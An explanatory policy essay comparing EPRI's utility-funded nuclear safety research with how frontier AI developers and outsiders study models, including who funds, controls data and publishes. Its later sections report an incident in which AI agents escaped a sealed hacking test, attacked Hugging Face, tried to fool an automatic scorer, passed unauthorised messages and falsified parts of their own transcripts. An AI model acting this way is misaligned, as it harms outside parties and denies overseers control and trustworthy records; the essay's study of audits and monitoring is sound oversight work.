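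Membership brought in $244 million in 2025. Federal and state contracts and grants supplied another $67 million, nearly twice as much as the year before. Most of the rest, about $194 million, came from extra payments and contracts for particular projects. This system lets members put money into the problems they face, but a safety question can go underfunded if no member wants to pay for the answer. EPRI requires all members to contribute to a technology innovation programme that can support some longer-term work, but that programme accounted for only about 6 per cent of its spending.

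Access to EPRI's results is uneven. In 1981 it said the public could have its technical information on request. It now gives away many results from its technology innovation programme, but it sells other reports, and some members receive credits to buy them. When EPRI joined an NRC project on how electrical cables age, the agreement allowed it to distribute its own reports to members under its internal policies.

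Report sales and royalties together brought in less than $3.5 million in 2025, under 1 per cent of EPRI's revenue, so selling reports to outsiders cannot be an important source of money. The better argument for restricting access is that utilities might stop paying dues if they could read everything free. Any body that depends on voluntary members faces this problem, but it applies less to safety findings than to advice on cutting maintenance costs. EPRI could publish the safety findings and sell the maintenance advice, although separating them would not always be easy.

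### Buyers and makers want different things

A reactor vendor may lose sales if research exposes a fault in its design. A utility that already owns the reactor may lose more if the fault stays hidden, because it will have to pay for the repair and for replacement electricity while the plant is shut. Utilities therefore have good reason to look for defects that vendors would rather not find. Bell recalled that utilities had realised they could no longer be "beholden to a couple of manufacturers". Michelson's warning before Three Mile Island came from a utility customer.

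EPRI's position is therefore different from that of a joint body of AI developers, whose members make the product themselves.

However, utilities and vendors also share interests. Both want existing reactors to keep running, prefer to avoid expensive new rules, and suffer if the public turns against nuclear power. A utility will want to know if a pipe is cracking, but it may be less keen on evidence that every plant of that type should shut down for inspection.

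Utilities and vendors also fund some research together. EPRI manages projects for owners groups, in which utilities join with one or more vendors, foreign utilities or other firms to study a specific problem. The group raises the money and sets the agenda, so EPRI's usual committees have less influence. This arrangement is sensible because only some utilities may have the problem, and the group can negotiate how much the vendor should contribute. It also let foreign utilities take part in the 1980s, when they could not join EPRI. Owners groups spent about $16 million on nuclear research in 1985, of which about $14 million went to industry contractors and $500,000 to universities.

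### What EPRI studies in a nuclear plant

From its early years, EPRI studied reactor safety and risk, as well as practical problems such as failing steam generators and cracked cooling pipes. Milton Levenson, who set up the nuclear programme, recalled that foreign governments soon began sending money and letting EPRI decide how to spend it. But the research programme did not ensure that utilities learned from one another's mistakes. EPRI had existed for six years when the operators at Three Mile Island repeated the mistake made by the crew at Davis-Besse.

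The utilities then set up a joint centre for analysing accidents, EPRI's Nuclear Safety Analysis Center. Starr and others at EPRI also helped to organise INPO.

The industry also responded by studying the accidents that the NRC was thinking of regulating. Separately from EPRI's main programme, utilities paid for the Industry Degraded Core Rulemaking project, which developed computer models of severe accidents and applied them to four reference plants. The project was also the industry's single point of contact with the NRC, which had begun its own large research programme on the same subject. Utilities had a direct financial interest in the results because the NRC could use the research to impose new requirements. The NRC's programme was a useful check because the NRC did not have to accept the industry's models.

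Cracking is probably the best example of a problem suited to pooled research. In boiling-water reactors, where the water that cools the core boils inside the reactor vessel, corrosion and stress can together crack metal parts. One plant may find too few cracks to learn how quickly they grow or where to look next, but many plants together can build a more useful record. EPRI runs a joint programme on these vessels and the parts inside them, and the NRC reviews its guidelines.

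EPRI's *Nuclear Sector Value Briefing* (2025) describes a recent tool from the programme that helps a utility decide whether a part with a known flaw can stay in service. A favourable answer benefits the utility greatly, because it can keep running the plant without replacing the part. The utility also has a strong reason to get the answer right, since a broken part could cost it far more than a replacement. But the replacement costs money now and the failure may never happen, so a manager under pressure could favour the optimistic answer. The NRC's review is therefore important, and it is efficient because the agency can examine one method and then check how each plant applies it.

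EPRI has similar guidelines for the internal parts of pressurised-water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island. It has revised them to reflect experience in operating plants, which would be harder for a single vendor or utility.

Fire is a different sort of problem because a fire in one room of a nuclear plant can damage the cables of several safety systems at once. The NRC and EPRI have published a joint method for estimating this risk. An analyst estimates how often a fire might start in each area, what equipment it could disable and how likely the reactor would then be to lose its cooling. If the regulator and the plant's owner use the same method, they can argue less about how to calculate the risk and more about whether the figures are right for that plant, but an error in the method can mislead them both.

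### Sharing tests with the regulator

The NRC and EPRI signed their first memorandum on cooperation in 1997, according to RadWaste Monitor's *NRC, EPRI Renew Co-Op Research Agreement*. The 2021 renewal ran to 30 September 2026 and covered six areas, including fire, ageing materials, risk estimates and new reactor technology. The NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* set terms meant to secure the benefits of joint research without letting the industry take part in regulation.

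EPRI and the NRC could share the cost of an experiment, exchange measurements and check together that the data were sound. They could not jointly interpret the results or decide what they meant for a rule, and the NRC had to do any regulatory analysis itself. EPRI could not act as the agency's adviser or claim its endorsement without written permission. Either side could leave a project with 30 days' notice, and the other could continue alone.

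The five parts of independence look quite different in a joint project and in EPRI's own research.

| | EPRI's own research | Joint projects with the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly members, with some government money | The two share costs or fund separate parts |
| Who chooses the question | EPRI, with advice from its members' committees | Both, by agreement |
| Who does the work | Mostly outside contractors | Staff or contractors of either side |
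| Who has the data | EPRI and its contractors | Both, with limits on EPRI's confidential material |
| Who can publish | EPRI, which restricts some reports | Either can release the final products |

Joint research clearly helps the regulator in some cases. Utilities are considering new kinds of fuel that should withstand accidents better, and the 2021 agreement acknowledges that to prepare for them, the NRC needs up-to-date knowledge of the industry's plans. NRC staff can learn about these plans through workshops and shared experiments before a formal application arrives, whereas the FAA lacked this sort of early knowledge about the 737 MAX.

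However, data and conclusions are less separate than the rules suggest. Under the same agreement, NRC staff planned to join EPRI's expert panels on the new fuels, and EPRI's staff could join the NRC's. The panels would help define the measures for judging a fuel's performance, so EPRI would help choose what counted as good performance, though the NRC alone would decide whether a fuel was safe enough. The two sides also had to agree on a joint project's objectives, scope and approach, so a question that might embarrass the industry could be dropped before anyone collected data. The NRC could still study it alone if it had the money.

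The public had to wait longer than the regulator for data from joint projects, which the NRC routinely withheld until the final report was ready. Before then, neither side could publish in a journal without written approval from a senior manager at each organisation. Delay can prevent people from drawing conclusions from unchecked measurements, but it also gives a funder some control over when bad results are published. If a joint experiment produced a result as awkward as the Semiscale tests did, the NRC would know at once, which is a great improvement on relying on a vendor, but outside scientists might not.

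EPRI also influences the NRC through other companies' applications. EPRI reports that an advanced reactor developer cited EPRI's study of TRISO fuel, which consists of tiny coated particles, when applying for a construction permit. The NRC accepted the fuel sections without asking a technical question. This may be because the study was excellent or because the agency did not look very hard, and EPRI's account does not give enough information to tell which.

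### Was it a sham?

In February 1973, before he had met EPRI's board, Starr went to a Senate hearing to explain the new institute and had to defend its independence. By Starr's later account, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader called the institute a sham, a way for the industry to hold off a federal agency, and predicted that it would fail because utilities would never support it.

Nader was wrong about the money. By the end of 1973, EPRI had 100 staff and was managing more than 150 projects worth over $164 million. He was largely right about the motive, since EPRI's own history describes how the industry organised itself to avoid Magnuson's bill. But an organisation founded to avoid regulation can still do good research. Starr responded by promising objective work and a public purpose. He also based the institute in Palo Alto, California, partly because he thought a Washington base would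 entangle it in politics and damage its scientific credibility.

EPRI still makes much the same reply. Its *Fifty Years of R&D Achievements* describes the institute as "rooted in independence and objectivity" and stresses that it is a non-profit organisation. The same publication carries a letter from EPRI's board chair, who was an executive at Southern Company. This is neither secret nor improper, but it shows that "independent" here means independent of any single company and of the government, not of the electricity industry.

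A senator raised a more specific doubt during the debate over the federal agency. He asked Richard Balzhiser, then a White House science official, whether a research body run by utilities would concentrate on things that used more electricity, such as electric vehicles. Balzhiser, who later became EPRI's president, thought such research would be in the public interest anyway. EPRI did go on to develop electric vehicles and new industrial uses of electricity, but it also worked on using power more efficiently, so the senator was partly right. Balzhiser may also have been right about the public interest, but research run by utilities can benefit the public and still leave out the questions that would benefit it most.

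### What pooling does well, and what it leaves out

The strongest case for EPRI is that most utilities could not do this work alone. In the 1980s, generally only large companies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Power had the people and money to do their own safety research. EPRI calculates that an average full nuclear member now gets an extra $89 of research for each dollar it puts into the basic programme. The nuclear programme works with the owners or operators of more than 360 reactors, nearly 85 per cent of the world's commercial units, so it can compare plants in a way that no single company could.

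Some of EPRI's research both saves money and improves safety. EPRI reports that a Chinese member used its work on chemistry and remote monitoring to cut workers' radiation dose during an outage by 30 per cent, while employing a quarter fewer radiation-protection contractors than the industry average. In another project, software cut the time to analyse inspection data from a reactor vessel's lid from four days to about three hours. EPRI chose these examples to persuade members of its value and did not verify members' reported savings, so they are better evidence of what members want than of how much safer their plants have become.

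Safety has often been a by-product of EPRI's research. In 1985, most of its nuclear programme aimed to make plants more economical. Safety and economy often go together, because a reliable plant has fewer failures. They can conflict when a utility wants to inspect less often or postpone replacing a part. EPRI's 2025 briefing includes research that let one American fleet save $24 million by deferring the replacement of valve actuators. The deferral may have been safe, but a body funded by utilities has more reason to look for parts that can last longer than for parts that should be replaced sooner.

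Members' immediate problems have also crowded out long-term work. Floyd Culler, who succeeded Starr in 1978, knew that helping utilities with daily problems would take money from long-term research. But the utilities were EPRI's clients and in deep trouble, and he would ask, "How can we say no?" Larry Papay, a utility executive who had helped advise EPRI on research, described this as a conscious decision to let longer-term research suffer. Culler's successor set up an office for exploratory research to restore some of it.

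In 1981 EPRI also had a policy of not studying the financial, management or institutional aspects of the utility industry. Such a rule may help rival companies to cooperate, but many safety problems are management problems. Under it, researchers could explain why a relief valve sticks open but not why a company left its engineers' warnings unanswered. INPO does examine management, but confidentially, so neither body publishes much research on how the industry behaves.

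Pooling can also make bias harder to detect. Oostrom's method for drug trials needed different funders to test the same product. EPRI's agreement with the NRC aims partly to avoid unnecessary duplication, which makes sense when a single experiment can cost millions of dollars. But if the industry and the regulator share one experiment, there are no separate results to compare. The NRC therefore has good reason to repeat some of the industry's most important tests itself, even when EPRI offers to share the cost.

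## AI developers in 2026: who studies frontier models, and with what access

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, do safety research on their own products, whereas the utilities that pay for EPRI's nuclear research run reactors that other companies designed. The AI developer fills all five roles in its safety research: it pays, chooses the question, does the work, holds the data and decides what to publish.

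Universities, non-profit groups and a few government bodies study the same models from outside. A university group can use a commercial model much as a customer does. It can choose its own question and publish without the company's permission, but the company keeps the training records, the logs of customer use and usually the weights. Outsiders who need more have to negotiate. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Outsiders therefore tend to give up some control over a study in return for seeing more of the model.

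### What each kind of access allows

Most outsiders study a model by sending it text and reading its replies, through a chatbot's website or a paid API. This is enough to count mistakes, look for bias or test whether a prompt gets round the safeguards. But an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The company can also change the model at any time, which makes results hard to reproduce.

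A developer that grants special access may switch off the filters, let evaluators use an unreleased model, or show them the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Researchers need the filters off to measure a skill such as hacking, because the filters exist to stop the model from using it. The result then describes the model without its protections, which can make a large difference. After OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would attack the systems around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Testing only the public product could easily have missed the problem, but results from the bare model alone would have overstated the danger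 to ordinary customers.

Researchers with a model's weights can run a fixed copy of it, examine its internal calculations and retrain it. Retraining matters most when the weights are public, since a malicious user could train the safeguards away. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its staff retrained the model to see how dangerous such a user could make it. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests advanced AI, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI's guidelines defined which recommendations were in scope, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough skill and computing power could run their own version of the experiment without OpenAI's permission.

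To explain why a model came to behave as it does, researchers with access to its weights also need to know what tasks it trained on and which behaviour the training rewarded.

| Access | Research it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Errors, bias, ways round safeguards | The model without its filters; unreleased models |
| Filters off, raw reasoning or unreleased models | Dangerous skills; misbehaviour during tests | Why training produced the behaviour |
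| Weights | Internal calculations; effects of retraining | Training data; the company's own filters |
| Training records | Where a behaviour came from | What customers do with the model |
| Usage logs | Harm in everyday use | Models still in development |
| Staff and internal documents | Whether the company follows its own rules and acts on warnings | The model's behaviour, unless evaluators can also run it |

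### What companies and universities publish

The companies hold the usage logs, so they are in the best position to study harm in everyday use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that they publish little about it. The team collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an AI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from a stated total of 9,439. They divided the credit for each paper by authorship, so a company with two of the four authors got credit for half a paper.

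By this count the universities published 3,578 generative AI papers of all kinds and the companies 1,527, but the companies' papers were cited more, about 120,000 times against 79,000. Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies' most influential safety work was on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release. Research on bias was far more prominent at universities.

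The team then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' matched. The search found 53 university papers on misinformation and 8 from companies. Only six company papers concerned how models influence people's behaviour, and no paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Accuracy was an exception, taking up about twice as large a share of the companies' papers as of the universities'. Companies published 24 papers on subjects such as coding errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), and universities published 28. Customers notice wrong answers, so companies have a commercial reason to study them.

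Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because detailed logs can reveal problems for which a company might be liable. They also blame a preoccupation with catastrophic risks from the model itself. This preoccupation partly reflects a disagreement about which dangers matter most, so a company that studies loss of control instead of addiction isn't necessarily avoiding bad news. The universities' 6 per cent also suggests that profit is only part of the explanation, since academics have no product to protect, though their lack of access to the logs limits what they can study.

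The counts are rough. The search for medical papers used only terms such as "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would have missed many papers about patients or diagnosis. The team did not collect papers from Meta's website, and one of OpenAI's most-cited papers seems to be missing. The total of 9,439 may count the safety papers twice, since it equals the study's figure for all generative AI papers plus its figure for safety papers. More importantly, the study counted only publications, and companies can do research they never publish. The team found some evidence that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

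One proposal from researchers would give verified academics limited samples of usage data, let accredited auditors see more under nondisclosure agreements, and let regulators demand whatever they needed. Companies that shared data would get some protection from lawsuits, because without it they would have good reason to refuse.

### Two inquiries into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be sealed off. AI agents, copies of the models that carry out tasks on their own, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

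OpenAI ran one inquiry itself. It promised oversight from its Safety and Security Committee and engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings (OpenAI, 2026). It also invited METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to carry out a separate inquiry at its offices, where they spent six days over three visits. OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both came out on 26 August.

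OpenAI and the outsiders agreed on seven questions, which mainly concerned what the agents did, why, how they worked together and whether they hid it. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

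OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It explained the end date by saying that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, which fits METR's evidence and Hugging Face's account. But agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages during training since May, and they kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The VIGOR researchers similarly cited a cut-off date to defend leaving out three heart attacks. OpenAI was more open, because it described the earlier and later events itself, but readers have only the company's account of them.

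#### What the outsiders could see

On the first visit the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this left gaps, so OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

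To see what was still missing, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The outsiders who first questioned Avandia were in a much worse position, because they had only summaries of trials.

But they could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for what they wanted. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They could therefore read what the agents had done but could not test whether different instructions would have changed the agents' behaviour.

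The investigators could not read that much text in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, for much of the analysis. OpenAI switched off the model's hacking filters for them and gave them about $400,000 worth of free use. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered most of the other agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they accept that they probably missed errors.

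#### Who controlled what the public read

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the terms. METR could say whether the cuts mattered, and it states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cuts it points out. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

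METR admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB has a similar reason to keep manufacturers cooperative, but it can issue subpoenas if they don't cooperate.

| | OpenAI's inquiry | METR and Redwood's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | OpenAI | METR, with about $400,000 of free model use from OpenAI |
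| Who chose the questions | OpenAI | Both sides, within dates set by OpenAI |
| Who did the work | OpenAI, with outside advisers | Three outsiders, relying heavily on an OpenAI model |
| Who held the data | OpenAI | OpenAI, which supplied what it agreed to share |
| Who controlled publication | OpenAI | METR and Redwood, after OpenAI's redactions |

#### What each report added

METR concluded that the agents in the attack had already found a way to generate the test answers, and that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. News reports had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI's summary calls searching for solutions online a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that already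 has them. METR's evidence is not conclusive. In a sample of 100 agents, its AI analysts judged that about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records, but nobody checked these classifications in detail.

METR also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that some had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small, easily spotted falsifications, which makes such records less reliable evidence for outsiders. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised OpenAI for leaving out the instructions it had given the agents. METR did not reprint them in full either, but it explains that OpenAI told the agents to use only one specified weakness and warned them that any other method would fail.

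OpenAI's own account contains some of the evidence most damaging to the company. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

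This resembles the unanswered memos at Babcock and Wilcox, where some people had also seen the danger before the accident. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the same day. METR had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response, so its report cannot explain why the warnings went no further, a question OpenAI is still reviewing.

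Outsiders also benefited from the victim having its own records. Hugging Face published its account in July, before OpenAI's full report, and included lines of code and evidence from its systems. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's systems, there would have been no second set of records to compare with OpenAI's.

### Arrangements still taking shape

The UK AI Security Institute, a publicly funded government body, tests models before release. It depends on developers for access, and the access they grant can be insufficient. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test whether the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. OpenAI also had no obligation to follow the institute's advice. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse to approve a drug until the company supplies the missing evidence.

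For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and review non-public evidence about the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside a company. Each developer received a private report and decided which non-public evidence about itself could appear in the public version. METR says the developers had no editorial control.

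METR also wants inquiries to become routine. It has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has asked companies to track such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst ones. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse the training data, but METR could do neither in the main case at OpenAI.

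In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its models, staff and records. The Hugging Face inquiry suggests why a longer stay would help. The investigators learned only on their third visit that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was an agent's name. An evaluator already in the building in May might also have heard about the first warnings. The evaluators' independence will depend on who pays them, whether they can open records without asking, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

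These promises are voluntary, as is the White House accord with AI companies. Illinois has turned to an audit law, and California to a registry of auditors. A legal duty can stop a company from turning auditors away, but an auditor the company chooses and pays still has the motive to be lenient that Stein and colleagues described.

Developers also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that its members fund. Members could reasonably use it to warn each other about hazards that several of them face, as airlines do by sharing flight data. But unlike EPRI's utilities, they would be exposing defects in their own products. Developers also give grants that let outside researchers do the work and sometimes choose the question, but a grant does not by itself give them access to weights or logs.

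### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit of an AI developer deserves. They want auditors to check a company's safety and security claims against non-public evidence, and to cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The Hugging Face breach six months later supported including internal models, since the main model involved was never meant for release.

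| Level | What the auditors rely on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company tells them, mostly about particular systems | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, covering risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
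| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, with broader checks on systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The Hugging Face inquiry is hard to assign to a single level. The investigators saw raw records and questioned staff, which goes well beyond reading a company's statements, but they covered one incident and relied on OpenAI for the data.

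Brundage and colleagues propose that full audits include access to a model's internal workings and training, and to the company's use of computing power, governance records and staff, in proportion to the level. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under strict nondisclosure agreements, or an AI system could summarise it for them. METR's experience suggests that the second method is risky, because its AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data.

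The proposal also tries to keep auditors independent of the companies. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient firm. A separate body, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, since a model or its filters can change within days.

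Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from more demand for audits. The paper nonetheless places the best current practice at the lowest level of its scale.

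## Which precedents support keeping AI safety research inside developers

Some people want AI companies to keep most safety research on their models in-house, and others want outsiders to take over more of it. Both groups cite older industries, and each can find some support in the nine cases from drugs, aviation and nuclear power. The cases differ mainly in who filled the five roles in the research.

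### The nine cases side by side

| Case | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who does the work | Who else sees the raw data | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant trials | Mostly the drug's maker | The maker, with advice from the FDA | Doctors whom the maker engages | The FDA | Mostly the maker, within newer disclosure rules |
| Vioxx and Avandia | Merck and GSK | The makers; since 2007 the FDA can order a study | The makers and their doctors | The FDA; a Duke University team for one Avandia trial | The makers and their co-authors |
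| ALLHAT, CATIE and RECOVERY | Mostly governments and charities | Public institutes and universities | Academic researchers | The researchers hold it; others can apply for RECOVERY's | The researchers, with a public institute in ALLHAT |
| Aircraft designees | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, under FAA rules | The manufacturer's engineers, some acting for the FAA | The FAA | Mostly the manufacturer |
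| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing, under FAA rules | Boeing, including its designees | The FAA, from incomplete documents | Boeing, until the inquiries |
| Crash inquiries, pilots' reports, shared flight data | Mostly the government | The NTSB; NASA; the FAA with the industry | The same bodies, with industry specialists | The NTSB, NASA or MITRE | The NTSB and NASA publish; MITRE holds the airlines' data |
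| Emergency cooling | The AEC, then the NRC | The AEC, then the NRC | Mainly government laboratories | The AEC, then the NRC | The AEC, which withheld results; then the NRC |
| Three Mile Island warning | Babcock and Wilcox | Its own engineers | Its own engineers | Nobody before the accident | The company, which did not warn its customers |
| EPRI | Mostly utilities | EPRI, with its members' committees | Mostly outside contractors | The NRC, in joint projects | EPRI, which restricts some reports |

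Manufacturers did most of the research needed to get products approved, while public bodies and universities led research to compare rival drugs, explain crashes or check vendors' calculations. An AI company can therefore cite drug trials as a precedent for testing its own model before release. Drug trials are a poor precedent for leaving the company to look for harms after release, because Congress decided in 2007 that the FDA needed its own system for finding harms from drugs already on the market.

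Someone outside the company could usually see the raw data, and the exceptions went badly. Nobody outside Babcock and Wilcox read its engineers' memos before Three Mile Island. For the 737 MAX, the FAA had a right to the records but worked from documents that left out the information it most needed.

Safety oversight often expands after a disaster. Congress let the FDA order safety studies after Vioxx, NASA began collecting pilots' reports after a crash near Dulles airport, and utilities founded INPO after Three Mile Island. The same is happening in AI, where Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. EPRI is a partial exception, because it was created more in response to the threat of a federal tax than to the 1965 blackout.

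Outsiders can learn a lot about a drug without the maker's help, but much less about a jet engine's fan blade. AI resembles drugs in that anyone can try a released model, but it resembles aircraft in that explaining the model's behaviour takes records and know-how that the developer holds.

These cases do not show how often in-house research fails. Vioxx, the 737 MAX and Three Mile Island are famous because they went wrong, while thousands of correct designee findings gave no one a reason to investigate. A collection of such cases therefore exaggerates failure. Pooled studies of drug trials are a better guide to the ordinary case, and they suggest that company funding distorts results modestly on average. A smaller bias understates failure, because an ignored warning usually becomes public only if an accident follows, and companies that ignored one without an accident are missing from the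 record.

### What insiders know

The case for concentration, meaning that safety research should stay mainly inside developers, has four premises: insiders know the product best, they have the models and the computing power, giving outsiders access puts the model weights at risk, and insiders can turn a finding into a fix sooner.

Much of this case comes from developers themselves. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave the need for safety research on the most capable models as a major reason for the company's existence. It added that a safety-minded organisation must also know how to build new findings into real systems quickly. But Anthropic also wanted a wide range of public and private bodies to support safety research, and planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. It did not claim that outsiders need little access. Bilal Chughtai set out both sides in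 *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* shortly before joining a frontier company's safety team.

The best support for the know-how premise is aviation's bird-strike test. The unheeded warning at Babcock and Wilcox supports both sides, because the danger was found by the company's own engineers and also by Michelson, who worked for a customer.

AI safety research also has outsiders like Michelson. According to Chughtai, most of the field's promising research programmes began outside the frontier companies, which adopted them once they looked useful. Redwood Research, for example, pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

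*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists the risk that evaluators who review several companies will carry tacit knowledge from one to another. This is an argument against outside access, but it also supports the outsiders' case, because evaluators could carry that knowledge only if they had been able to learn it.

Defenders of concentration can reply that AI know-how goes out of date quickly, so an evaluator who worked inside a company only months ago may already be behind. This is a fair point, and it favours long or repeated stays over single visits. But long stays could weaken an evaluator's independence. Chughtai warns that people who work at a frontier company tend to drift towards their colleagues' views, and that owning shares in the company makes it harder to think objectively about risk. An embedded evaluator would not own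 shares, but would still spend time with the people being evaluated and might come to share their views.

### Access to models and computing power

Anthropic argued in 2023 that small models are a poor substitute for large ones in safety research, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. It also argued that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow. One method that needs large models is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

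The emergency cooling dispute supports this, because nobody could be sure what Semiscale's results meant for a full-sized reactor.

Most outsiders cannot afford to develop a leading AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars and estimates that it has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Independent researchers therefore cannot repeat a company's training to check its decisions. The companies also have internal models that are more capable than anything they sell, and this gap may widen. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers clearly addressed whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models to themselves,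 and only a fifth expected a public release.

These facts show that safety researchers need large models, but not that they must work for the company that trained them. The FDA and the Duke team checked drug trials from the patients' records, without repeating the trials. Testing a finished model is far cheaper than training one. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models worth about $400,000 for the Hugging Face inquiry, well under 1 per cent of the cost of developing a leading model.

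The premise is stronger for research on the causes of behaviour. To learn whether a particular reward taught a model to lie, researchers may have to retrain the model without that reward, and only the developer can easily do this at full size. One option, based on LOFT, is for the government to pay for a smaller version of the model and use it to check the theory.

Another answer is for companies to pool resources. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes shared computing power for safety tests, which would help smaller developers most, and jointly built models for evaluation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models only, so neither had to open the models it was still developing. A rival has the skill to find faults and a reason to look for them, but also a reason to exaggerate them. In the drug trials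 Oostrom studied, the sponsorship effect was widest between rival companies.

### Security of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, starts with preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of the company's models. Each additional person with access gives an attacker another way in, and outside evaluators may work in offices that are easier to break into than the developer's.

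Soviet spies obtained the Manhattan Project's secrets, so the worry about leaks is reasonable. But keeping the research inside the project did not protect those secrets, because the best known of the spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked at Los Alamos.

Safety regulators and auditors have also handled confidential material for decades. FDA officers copy trial records, and the NTSB lets competing companies work on the same crash investigation. Brundage and colleagues add that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the hackers they hire to test their defences.

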